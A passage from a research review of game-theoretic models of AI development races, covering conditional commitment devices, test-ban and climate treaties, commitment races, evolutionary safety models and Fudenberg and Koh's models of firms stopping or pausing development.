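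With a conditional device, country 2 can instead commit to admit inspectors only if country 1's device already binds it to offer 0.6 to a strong army and a smaller share to a weak one, and not to exploit the weak point. Country 1 learns nothing if it chooses any other device.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible payoff that is individually rational for players who know their own secrets but not their rivals'. These include efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better, given the true facts, without somebody doing worse. An earlier theorem in Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who cannot verify each other's secrets, so it also requires that nobody have a reason to lie. This requirement, which verified disclosure removes, rules out the division above because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

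For AI developers, the secret could be how capable their unreleased models are. To prove it, a developer might have to show test results, training methods or security arrangements that a rival could exploit. A conditional device would let each developer open its records only to a rival that had bound itself not to exploit them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn they are nearly level may cut safety sharply, because they remain free to act on what they learn. If developers use the device to fix their response to every possible finding before the inspection, learning that the gap is narrow can't make them race faster. But the theorem doesn't make a pause attractive to a developer that would rather race. A developer that turns out to be far ahead, and sees little danger in racing, must still get at least as much from the deal as it could secure by refusing.

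These commitments are hard to make because disclosures must be impossible to fake and players must show that the code they share governs their behaviour. Sharing code may also reveal the secret it was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what the devices permit. They judged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and power to commit.

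They also show how programs could do this without being identical. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the others and cooperates if they do. The unconditional cooperation stops the simulations from going on forever, but it makes the programs slightly exploitable. A player who deviates can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of it when ε is 0.01.

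### Treaties and contracts

An ordinary contract is a simple device of this kind, because each signature takes effect only if the other party signs the same document. Some treaties also name the parties that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. A listed state can therefore ratify without risking being bound alone, much as A can safely choose the flexible device. The clause also refers to ratification rather than testing, so it avoids the circularity of "I pause if you pause".

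It also gives every listed state a veto. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the United States and China have signed but not ratified, and the treaty has never entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a looser condition. It needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. Similarly, if a pause in AI development requires every state or company near the frontier to join, any one of them can block it, but if it leaves some out, those that join may pause while others race.

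The theorems also assume commitment devices that enforce themselves, which both kinds of agreement lack. A contract needs a court to enforce it, but no court can reliably compel a powerful state, and competition law may stop companies from even agreeing to hold back products.

Commitment devices also have to be visible to the other side. Everyone can see who has ratified a treaty, but they can't tell from its text whether a party is secretly training a model. Kalai and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether handing a decision to an agent can change a game if the other side can't observe the arrangement.

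Finally, the owners of real rules can often change them after reading a rival's, unlike the owners of submitted programs. The test-ban treaty lets a state withdraw with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A company can revise its own policy even more easily, including one that refers to competitors, as Anthropic's does. A developer that can rewrite its rule can still wait for its rival to commit and then choose what to do. A notice period at least gives the rival time to respond, if the developer withdraws openly.

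### Commitment races

Stronger commitment devices might make matters worse. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that the power to commit rewards those who commit early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, and so give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect to benefit. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being first means committing before learning what the other has committed to, whether or not the other committed earlier in time. Each side therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, and they may lock in demands that can't both be met.

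The lopsided deal described earlier shows how this could happen in an AI race. If A irrevocably proposes the lottery worth 3.4 to itself and 1 to B, with racing as the fallback, B does best to accept. But B has the same reason to make the mirror-image demand before it reads A's. If both make these demands, the proposals don't match, and each gets 0.9 instead of the 3 each would have received from a joint pause.

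B could discourage A's greedy demand by accepting it only some of the time. If B accepts with a probability just below 0.84 and otherwise races, A's expected payoff is slightly less than 3, so A would have done better to propose the joint pause. This deters A only if A foresees the policy and responds to it. If A has already committed, B's refusals hurt both. B also needs an idea of what is fair. A payoff of 3 each is an obvious candidate between equals, but a leader and a laggard may not agree on what is fair.

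*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about superintelligent agents, offers a different reply. It contends that each side can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other's commitment. It adds penalties that keep the losses from small mismatches low. For example, two sides that each demand 51 percent of a pie get 47 percent each. But its author soon reported a possibly fatal flaw. A side may benefit from adding an exception for rivals that became immovable without knowing about the exception, and rivals would then benefit from becoming immovable again.

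Agents could also commit to rules that take account of what they learn later. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), accepts that this prevents commitments that overlook basic contingencies. However, each side still gains by limiting how much its decisions depend on the other's, so the two could still make incompatible demands.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni therefore focuses on making a clash less harmful. He describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done, which does the same damage as a detection lag. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them do better, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, they might make the same demands but agree to honour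 the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails.

One version lets the players' programs renegotiate after a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, find that under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, they prefer to include this step, and that it leaves each with at least what it would have got by conceding to the other's demand. In the AI race, two developers that both demanded 3.4 would then be guaranteed 1 each instead of 0.9, though they might get more.

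The existing proof assumes that the players commit independently of each other and can verify how each program would have responded to different rivals. Making clashes less harmful could also encourage players to demand more. As a safeguard, DiGiovanni proposes that a player make the same demand whether or not its rival agrees to the scheme, so that taking part doesn't weaken the rival's bargaining position.

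## Conditionally safe developers in evolutionary race models

A conditional rule can also spread without a binding device, if players who follow it do well and others copy them. Evolutionary game theory models this process with a population of players who each follow one strategy and meet in pairs or groups. From time to time a player compares its payoff with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely the player is to switch to the other's strategy. Players don't have to work out a best reply. Occasionally a player tries a strategy at random, which then dies out or takes over. The model's output is the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

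*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to an AI race between two developers. In each round, each developer chooses to work safely or unsafely. Working safely costs c and moves the developer forward one step, so it is a form of pacing rather than a pause. Working unsafely costs nothing and moves the developer forward s steps, where s > 1. The two share each round's market revenue, b, in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W steps wins a prize, B, which they split if they tie.

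A developer that always skips safety has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and one that skips it half the time has half that risk. Unsafe work may also come to light in any round, and the developer then loses that round's revenue.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. This is a rival trigger, but unlike the grim trigger, it returns to safe development after the rival does. The main examples use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and a population of 100. A player copies another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the other's advantage in average payoff per round and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 10 gives a 73 percent chance of copying.

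### Short races

When W is 100, the prize is worth far more than the revenue earned during the race. If p_r is 0.6 and unsafe work is never detected, the formulas give these average payoffs per round.

| Developer's strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe | Rival conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 2.0 | 51 |

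Developers earn 51 each when all of them are safe and 30.8 each when all are unsafe, but the unsafe strategy earns more against every rival and takes over the population.

Conditional safety barely helps a developer against an unsafe rival. By the time the conditionally safe developer copies its rival, the rival is half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival finishes first and takes the whole prize. A grim trigger can work in a repeated game despite a short detection lag, but here a lag of one round is enough to lose the race.

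Two boundaries follow from the size of the prize. If everyone is unsafe, developers win prizes s times as often as if everyone is safe, but keep them only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is therefore better for the population when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. For safety to spread, however, safe developers have to earn more than unsafe ones in an evenly mixed population, a condition called risk dominance. In that population, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against safe rivals and half of it against unsafe ones, while a safe developer wins half against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones. Safety therefore spreads only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

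With s at 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. In what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and also earns the population more. In the dilemma zone, between the boundaries, unsafe work spreads although everyone would earn more by being safe. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safety spreads by itself.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers in each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. Its upper boundary is 0.88 for three developers and 0.94 for five. A higher chance of catching unsafe work makes almost no difference in a short race, because a developer that is caught loses one round's revenue and can still win the prize.

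### Long races

When W is a million, the prize adds only about 0.01 per round, and which strategy spreads depends on the revenue earned along the way. Falling half a step behind no longer matters much. The table shows the disaster risk above which each safe strategy spreads against the unsafe one.

| Chance of being caught in a round | Always safe spreads above | Conditionally safe spreads above | All safe earns more than all unsafe above |
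|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | any risk | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Without detection, copying a rival's behavior protects a developer from repeated exploitation, and conditional safety spreads at much lower risks than unconditional safety. When detection is frequent, unconditional safety spreads at lower risks than conditional safety, because a developer that stays safe takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught, while one that has copied its rival's unsafe behavior can be caught too.

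The table also contains the opposite dilemma. At a disaster risk between 0.25 and 0.50 and with no detection, conditional safety spreads although developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there. That conclusion depends on which developers suffer the disaster. In the main model, a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one never suffers a disaster, even though it is unsafe in every round but the first. When Han and colleagues let a disaster hit both developers, the threshold for conditional safety to spread rises to 0.50 and this dilemma disappears.

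### Pledges before the race

Copying an unsafe rival fails in a short race because the rival keeps its lead. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets safe developers slow an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to share knowledge with it or reporting it to the authorities. The sanction starts in the round after the unsafe move and also slows the developer that imposes it.

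Suppose punishment cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If it cuts the punisher's speed only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher overtakes within three more rounds and wins. Punishers can then spread even in the innovation zone, where developers would earn more by skipping safety. The researchers call this over-regulation. If punishing instead cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, the offender still wins, though it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, and a lot of unsafe work remains in the dilemma zone.

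*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage before the race at which each developer can commit to working safely in every round. The agreement holds only if both developers accept it, and whoever commits pays a small cost, ε, per round. Only a developer that breaks an agreement can be punished. The model has five strategies, given plain names here.

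| Strategy | Commits? | If an agreement stands | If none stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledger | yes | safe, never punishes | unsafe |
| Enforcer | yes | safe, punishes a violator | unsafe |
| Cheat | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| Safe outsider | no | – | safe |
| Unsafe outsider | no | – | unsafe |

When s is 1.5, unsafe outsiders dominate in the innovation zone, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe outsiders in the compliance zone and the rest of the dilemma zone. Most developers in each zone thus behave in the way that earns them the most. Some cheats survive when punishing them greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff.

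Enforcers succeed where conditionally safe developers failed because a rival's refusal to commit reveals its plan before the race begins, which removes the detection lag. When an enforcer meets an unsafe outsider, no agreement stands, so both are unsafe from the first round and neither gets a head start. Each expects 77(1 − p_r) per round, while two enforcers get 51 − ε each, where ε is the payoff lost by pledging. Enforcers therefore do better than unsafe outsiders once p_r passes about 0.34 (slightly more for larger ε), almost exactly the point at which safety becomes better for everyone.

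The sanction is still necessary because a cheat hides its plan. Plain pledgers leave sanctioning to the enforcers, and cheats can exploit them. But once p_r is above about 0.67, a lone unsafe developer earns less than the safe developers around it, so developers can stay safe without pledges.

Punishing all unsafe work is harmful in this model when p_r is low, and a regulator may not know p_r until the technology is in wide use. Under the voluntary scheme, developers that expect to gain from skipping safety decline to commit and go unpunished. The result is similar when an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations, rather than a rival developer, punishes violators. A weaker institutional sanction, which cuts speed by 0.5 instead of 1, leaves more unsafe work in the dilemma zone. The model doesn't count the cost of running the institution.

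It also counts only what developers earn. Suppose a disaster in an unsafe race cost outsiders ten times the prize. The risk above which safety is better overall would fall from 0.33 to about 0.03. Developers' own payoffs wouldn't change, so at risks between 0.03 and 0.33 they would still refuse to commit, and the scheme would leave them free to continue. Exempting developers who never pledged is a serious weakness when the technology could do great harm to others.

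### People and language models in the same race

The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a short version of this model, lasting nine rounds on average. The paper's theoretical part adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. Against a rival that is always safe, this strategy takes one unsafe step, stays safe from then on and wins by half a step at little risk. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks in the experiment (10, 60 and 90 percent).

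At 90 percent, the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to be conditionally safe. Part of the reason is specific to this model, in which only a winner can suffer a disaster. A conditionally safe player who falls half a step behind an unsafe rival therefore loses the prize but escapes the risk.

With strong selection, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. The 338 people in the analysis chose unsafe work 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time at those three levels. To fit the model to these choices, the researchers had to assume very weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy. The results did not support the preregistered prediction that people would choose more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent.

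Exploratory analysis gives more support to the idea that participants played conditionally. The odds that a participant would be unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe move in the previous round, and participants who were behind tended to take more risks. These are associations, since each choice also depends on everything that came before it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players. These choices may not reflect much strategy. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent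 of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

### A handful of firms and perhaps one race

The evolutionary results assume a population of about 100 that learns from many races, but frontier AI has a handful of developers. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts expected in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that a race might end with only two strong teams.

Imitation is more dangerous when there are few developers. In a large population, a safe developer can do well by meeting other safe developers. If there are only two firms and one is unsafe, the safe firm earns 0.6 per round and the unsafe one earns 152(1 − p_r), where p_r is the probability of disaster. Copying the more successful firm then means copying the unsafe one unless disaster is almost certain. With five firms that meet in pairs, the probability of disaster above which safety spreads in a short race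 is about 0.85, compared with 0.78 in a large population.

If there is only one race, firms will learn its result too late to change how they race. Imitation might still describe how firms settle on habits over many product releases, where the losses are small and visible, but they can't learn by imitation how likely a disaster is at the end of a race that has never been run. The payoff comparisons don't depend on imitation and can apply to a few firms that reason about each other, much as in the one-choice models.

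Those payoffs also change if there is only one race. The model divides earnings by the number of rounds, so a developer that finishes in two-thirds of the time counts as earning the prize 1.5 times as fast. This makes sense if the developer can then enter another race. If it can't, two unsafe developers compete for the same prize as two safe ones and may lose it to a disaster. When earnings are totalled per race instead, safety is better for both developers at almost any p_r, so the innovation zone and the danger of over-regulation nearly vanish. Enforcers who can rely on one another then have a reason to commit at much lower levels of risk.

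But in a single race the sanction has to be stronger, because a cheat that wins slowly still wins the full prize. The costly peer punishment doesn't deter cheating because it leaves the punisher at a standstill, so the cheat still wins. The weaker institutional sanction doesn't either, because it cuts the cheat's speed to 1, the same as its safe rival's, and the cheat keeps its half-step lead. To deter cheating at low risks, the sanction has to make the cheat lose. Without a sanction, a developer gains by breaking the agreement whenever p_r is below about one half, and company pledges have so far carried no comparable penalty.

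## Two firms that can stop only once

If a firm that stops can never restart, no sanction is needed to keep it stopped. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyzes such a race. In the August 2026 version, which supplies most of the results below, each of two identical firms advances its technology at the same constant speed until it stops for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from the technology it has built, but those profits shrink as long as its rival advances.

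While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped. The hazard, or probability of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the frontier and never falls as the frontier rises. It is as if the disaster lay at some unknown level of technology and would occur when the leader reached it. A firm that stops alone is no safer, because its rival is still moving towards that level.

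Each firm's strategy specifies when it will stop if its rival is still advancing, and when it will stop if its rival has stopped. A firm can therefore adopt the strategy "I will stop if you stop", which it could not do in the models where each side chooses once.

### The ceiling on the frontier

Suppose the firms have equally advanced technology, and one considers advancing a little further while its rival stands still. The advance would raise all the firm's future profits by some proportion, but expose them all to the hazard. Advancing is worthwhile if the proportional gain per unit of time is greater than the hazard. The ceiling is the first level of technology at which the hazard is at least as large as that gain.

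If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier past the ceiling. The proof uses backward induction, which works out the last decision first. Suppose B has already stopped when A reaches the ceiling. A stops too, because the hazard now outweighs the gain from a bigger lead. Now suppose both are still active at the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and, as the only active firm left, stops too, so A keeps its profits with no further risk. If A goes on, its best case is that B stands still, and even then A would do better to stop, so both firms stop.

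Neither firm needs to bind itself for this to work. A firm whose rival has just stopped prefers to keep going if it is below the ceiling and to stop too if it is at or above it. This same rule, which has both a capability trigger and a rival trigger, was the best reply in every situation of the simple two-developer game.

The frontier can still be very dangerous even if it has a ceiling. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises the value of its market at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, pulling ahead also raises a firm's market share at a rate of 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Their formulas give the following results.

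| Stopping point | Frontier | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms, if they could bind themselves to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Best for a firm whose rival never left the starting line | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

When both firms advance, their gains in market share cancel out and only the growth of 0.3 remains, so they would jointly choose to stop at 1.0. But each firm also counts the share it could take from the other, which brings its gain to 0.8. The ceiling is therefore where the hazard reaches 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the frontier ends between the levels in the second and third rows of the table.

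The firms would not both stop at the joint optimum of 1.0, because a firm that saw its rival stop there would carry on alone. The same is true of any joint stop below the ceiling, so the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different points below it. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which both stop at the ceiling of 3.5. If market share were about 1.8 times as sensitive to a lead, one firm could do better by stopping early. Its rival would soon have most of the market and little more to gain, so the rival would stop before the ceiling too.

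A higher hazard lowers the ceiling. Doubling the hazard at every level would lower the ceiling from 3.5 to 1.7, and the chance of disaster on the way to it from 78 to 63 percent. The firms' response would more than offset the greater danger, provided they knew about it.

### News of a stop arrives late

In the next version of the model, when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random detection lag. The detection rate is ω per unit of time, so the average lag is 1/ω. Without that news, a firm can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing.

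Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with four constants:

- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them.
- λ is the hazard while either firm is advancing.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

The hazard λ is greater than α, so the firms have already reached the ceiling, and each would stop at once if it knew that the other had. If both stop now, each earns its current profit for ever, which is worth 1/r times that profit. If both race for ever, profits grow at the rate α − β but firms discount them at r + λ, because a disaster may end them. Racing is therefore worth

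1/(r + λ − α + β).

A firm that stops first, while its rival races until it gets the news, sees its profits shrink at the rate β and remains exposed to the hazard. With probability ω per unit of time, the news arrives, the rival stops, and the remaining profits are safe and worth 1/r times their level at that moment. Stopping first is therefore worth

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

Setting the two values equal and multiplying out gives

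(r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(r + λ + β + ω).

Most terms cancel, which leaves ω(λ − α + β) = rα. The critical detection rate is therefore

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, it is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 time units. (These numbers break one of the paper's stated conditions, r > α − β, but the values remain finite because r + λ is greater than α − β.)

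At or below the critical rate, racing for ever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped first would expect to be worse off. This is the worst equilibrium but not the only one. If each firm expects the other to stop at a particular moment, both will stop then, however slowly news travels. Above the critical rate, both firms stop at some finite time in every equilibrium, unless a disaster comes first.

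A lag of 15 is surprisingly long. With a hazard of 1, disaster arrives after one time unit on average, so at the critical rate it comes before the news of a stop 15 times out of 16. A firm still accepts that risk because a safe future is worth 10 times its current profit, while an endless race is worth only 1.18 times. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the numbers. If α were 0.9 instead of 0.5, progress would be almost as profitable as it is dangerous, and the lag would fall from 15 to about 4. Impatience also shortens it, while a higher hazard or greater losses from a rival's progress lengthen it.

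### Who stops first

Even when news of a stop arrives fast enough that stopping first is better than racing forever, each firm would rather the other stopped first. At a detection rate of 0.5, which means an average lag of two time units, stopping first is worth 3.24 times current profit. Continuing to race after the rival has stopped, then stopping when the news arrives, is worth 5.45 times. Each firm would get 10 times current profit if they stopped together, but each has a reason to wait for the other to stop, a situation economists call a war of attrition.

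Faster detection shortens the contest because it reduces what a firm gains by holding out. At a detection rate of 100, the firm that stops second gains only about 0.07 more than the firm that stops first, while each firm loses 7.5 for every time unit that both delay. A joint delay of about 0.01, which equals the average detection lag, would cancel that gain.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, in every equilibrium the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of the same order as the lag. In the example, this guarantee applies only when the detection rate is above about 18.3, and it is loose. At a rate of 100, it limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 time units, which is 18 times the average lag and could mean a 16 percent chance of disaster. At rates between 1/15 and 18.3, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the result doesn't limit how late the stop comes.

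The firm that has stopped wants the lag to end, because the lag now hides its restraint rather than a defection, as it did with a grim trigger. A real firm could shorten the lag by announcing its stop and letting inspectors into its data centres, but the model leaves out this option by fixing ω. It would be hard for the firm to prove that it had no other project running elsewhere.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

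So far each firm has been certain that the other responds to incentives. Now suppose that each firm has a probability p of being willing to stop, and otherwise never stops. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds, p/(1 − p). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused, but such statements are weak evidence about p, since a firm that would never stop could say the same.

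The table gives the value of four plans at a detection rate of 0.5, again as multiples of current profit.

| Plan | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race for ever, like the rival | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first, before any news of the rival | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop at a moment when a willing rival also stops | 10 | 0.74 |
| Let that moment pass, and stop only on news of the rival's stop | 5.45 | 1.18 |

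Stopping first instead of racing gains 2.07 if the rival is willing and loses 0.44 if it isn't. It pays when the odds that the rival is willing are at least 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21. For a joint stop at an expected moment, the relevant alternative is to wait for proof. Stopping on time gains 4.55 over waiting if the rival is willing and again loses 0.44 if it isn't, so it requires odds of only about 0.096. These two thresholds create three regions:

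- **Low trust (p below about 9 percent).** No firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust (p from 9 to 17 percent).** Willing firms may stop together at once or race for ever. Both are equilibria, because nobody wants to stop first but everyone willing would join an expected joint stop.
- **High trust (p above 17 percent).** Stopping together is still an equilibrium, and the probability that two willing firms race for ever is at most (0.21 divided by the odds)². At p = 50 percent, where the odds are 1, this is about 4 percent.

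The last figure applies only when both firms are willing to stop. At p = 50 percent, three pairs in four include at least one firm that never stops, and for those pairs disaster is certain. Greater trust can keep willing firms from causing a disaster by mistake, but it doesn't help when a rival will never stop.

The thresholds are low because an endless race is worth so little in this example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, racing would be worth more and there would be no medium region. Willing firms would then race forever in every equilibrium unless p was above about 38 percent.

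### When faster detection makes matters worse

When each firm can detect sooner that the other has stopped, stopping first is safer because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by letting an agreed moment pass and waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. As the detection rate rises, the odds needed for stopping first therefore fall, while the odds needed for stopping together rise.

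Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with trust fixed at odds of 0.09, or p of about 8 percent.

| Detection rate | Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.074 | 0.43 | a joint stop is possible |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.21 | both race for ever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | both race for ever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.086 | one firm can stop first and the other follow |

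The joint stop fails once the detection rate passes about 0.43, because a willing firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops and there is nothing to detect. Cooperation becomes possible again at a rate of about 1.79, when the other firm would respond to a first stop soon enough to justify the risk of going first. Between those rates, all equilibria lead to disaster. Better monitoring that cut the average lag from four time units to one would therefore remove the only chance of stopping.

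Cooperation also returns in a weaker form than before. At a detection rate of 2, the paper's upper bound on the probability that two willing firms race forever is 90 percent, and even instant detection lowers it only to 30 percent. At odds of 0.09, both firms are willing less than 1 percent of the time, so monitoring could make little difference to the overall risk.

The effect also occurs in less hopeless cases. With a hazard of 0.6, the same formulas produce it at odds of 0.58, or p of about 37 percent. A joint stop then fails at a detection rate of about 0.30, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at a rate of about 0.53.

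This complicates Katzke and Futerman's case for verification. In this model, monitoring always helps when each side is sure that the other is willing to stop. When they are unsure, an agreement that both will stop on a set date may work better if neither expects quick proof that the other has stopped. Inspectors who report within days might be more useful when the agreement has one side stop first.

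### Restarts, more firms and lasting risk

Fudenberg and Koh justify the assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that a firm might have to rebuild its teams, infrastructure and organization before it could restart. This assumption fits a company that leaves the field better than one that suspends a training run. It may also exaggerate the danger of stopping first. A firm whose rival never follows is left with 0.74 instead of 1.18, but if it could resume, it would lose only the progress it missed while waiting.

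Because stopping is irreversible, a firm that has stopped also cannot punish a rival that continues. The July 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin* notes that the ceiling would no longer apply if firms could resume. Threats to resume could support an early joint stop, including one at a level both firms prefer, but they could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

There is also a ceiling with more than two firms, though it may be higher. Each firm that stops at the ceiling knows that the others will see it stop, and the same argument applies to each firm in turn, down to the last active one. In the market-share example, each of five level firms has four-fifths of the market left to take instead of half, so the gain from pulling ahead rises from 0.8 to 1.1 and the ceiling from 3.5 to 4.3.

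More firms may also add to the hazard directly. An appendix to the August version shows that this needn't restrain them. The last firm to stop faces only the risk it creates itself, so the ceiling depends on the hazard from a single active firm. If each firm in the two-firm example added the full original hazard, the ceiling would still be 3.5, but the chance of disaster before reaching it would rise from 78 to 95 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models any number of laboratories, also finds that total risk rises with the number of laboratories in its calibrated cases.

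The results on delay and trust cover only two firms. Trust becomes harder to maintain in a larger group, and one firm that never stops is enough to leave everyone at risk. If each firm independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing is 81 percent for two firms but only 59 percent for five.

The assumption that matters most is that the risk ends when development does. Suppose instead that the hazard stays at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. The value of stopping is then current profit divided by r + λ, rather than by r, and stopping no longer removes the existing danger. It only prevents the danger from growing. If the hazard is rising at a rate of λ′, the ceiling becomes the point where the proportional gain from advancing is no greater than

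λ′/(r + λ).

A high but constant hazard does not slow the race, because λ′ is then zero. The example used for delay and trust has this kind of hazard. If its risk persisted after both firms had stopped, each firm would do best to race forever, whatever it knew or believed about its rival. In the market-share example, the hazard grows, but λ′/(r + λ) never exceeds 0.4 and the gain from pulling ahead is 0.8, so the result no longer limits the frontier.

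Greater danger can prolong the race. If the hazard is higher by the same amount at every level, λ′ stays the same and λ′/(r + λ) falls, so firms advance further before stopping. The July version's explanation is that firms already in severe danger have little future profit to protect.

The right assumption for AI depends on the kind of disaster. If a system escapes control when developers first build it, the risk comes mostly from development, and stopping removes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's other example, an AI system enables bad actors to build a deadly synthetic pathogen. That danger could remain for as long as people had access to the system, even if every developer had stopped.

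## Two firms that can pause and resume

A firm that suspends a training run can usually start again, and the systems it has already built may stay dangerous while it waits. Fudenberg and Koh allow for both in a second model, published in September 2026 as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They ask when two profit-maximizing firms will slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race) and can change it at any time. Its capability is its accumulated progress, so it gains one unit per unit of time at full speed and never loses any. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. If g is 1/2, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

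There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends on the distance between the frontier and the threshold, and it stays the same or rises as that distance grows. A joint stop removed the risk at once in *Racing to Ruin*, but here the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up with the frontier.

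A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time. As before, α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The discount rate r is greater than α − β. The values below are again multiples of current profit.

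### Pacing as an if-then rule

The strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing tells a firm what to do in three situations:

- If the firms are level, race while below the threshold and advance at speed g once on it. If the frontier is a little above the threshold, pause until safety catches up. If it is far above, race.
- If behind, race until level.
- If ahead, do whatever is most profitable given that the rival is racing to catch up. The leader may slow down at once, race some distance and then pause, or race for ever.

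The rule combines a capability trigger with a rival trigger. It depends only on where the firms and the threshold are now, not on the firms' past behavior. If one firm has raced ahead and the other then draws level, both go back to pacing, provided the threshold is close enough. Under a grim trigger, they would never return to pacing after one firm had raced.

In this model, a follower encourages restraint by catching up, so its strategy differs from the simple promise "I pause if you pause". Pausing while behind would preserve the leader's advantage and delay the moment when both firms pace together, which would make the leader less willing to slow down.

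### Three levels of risk

Suppose the firms start level, with the frontier exactly on the threshold. If both pace for ever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they face no risk. Pacing is therefore worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

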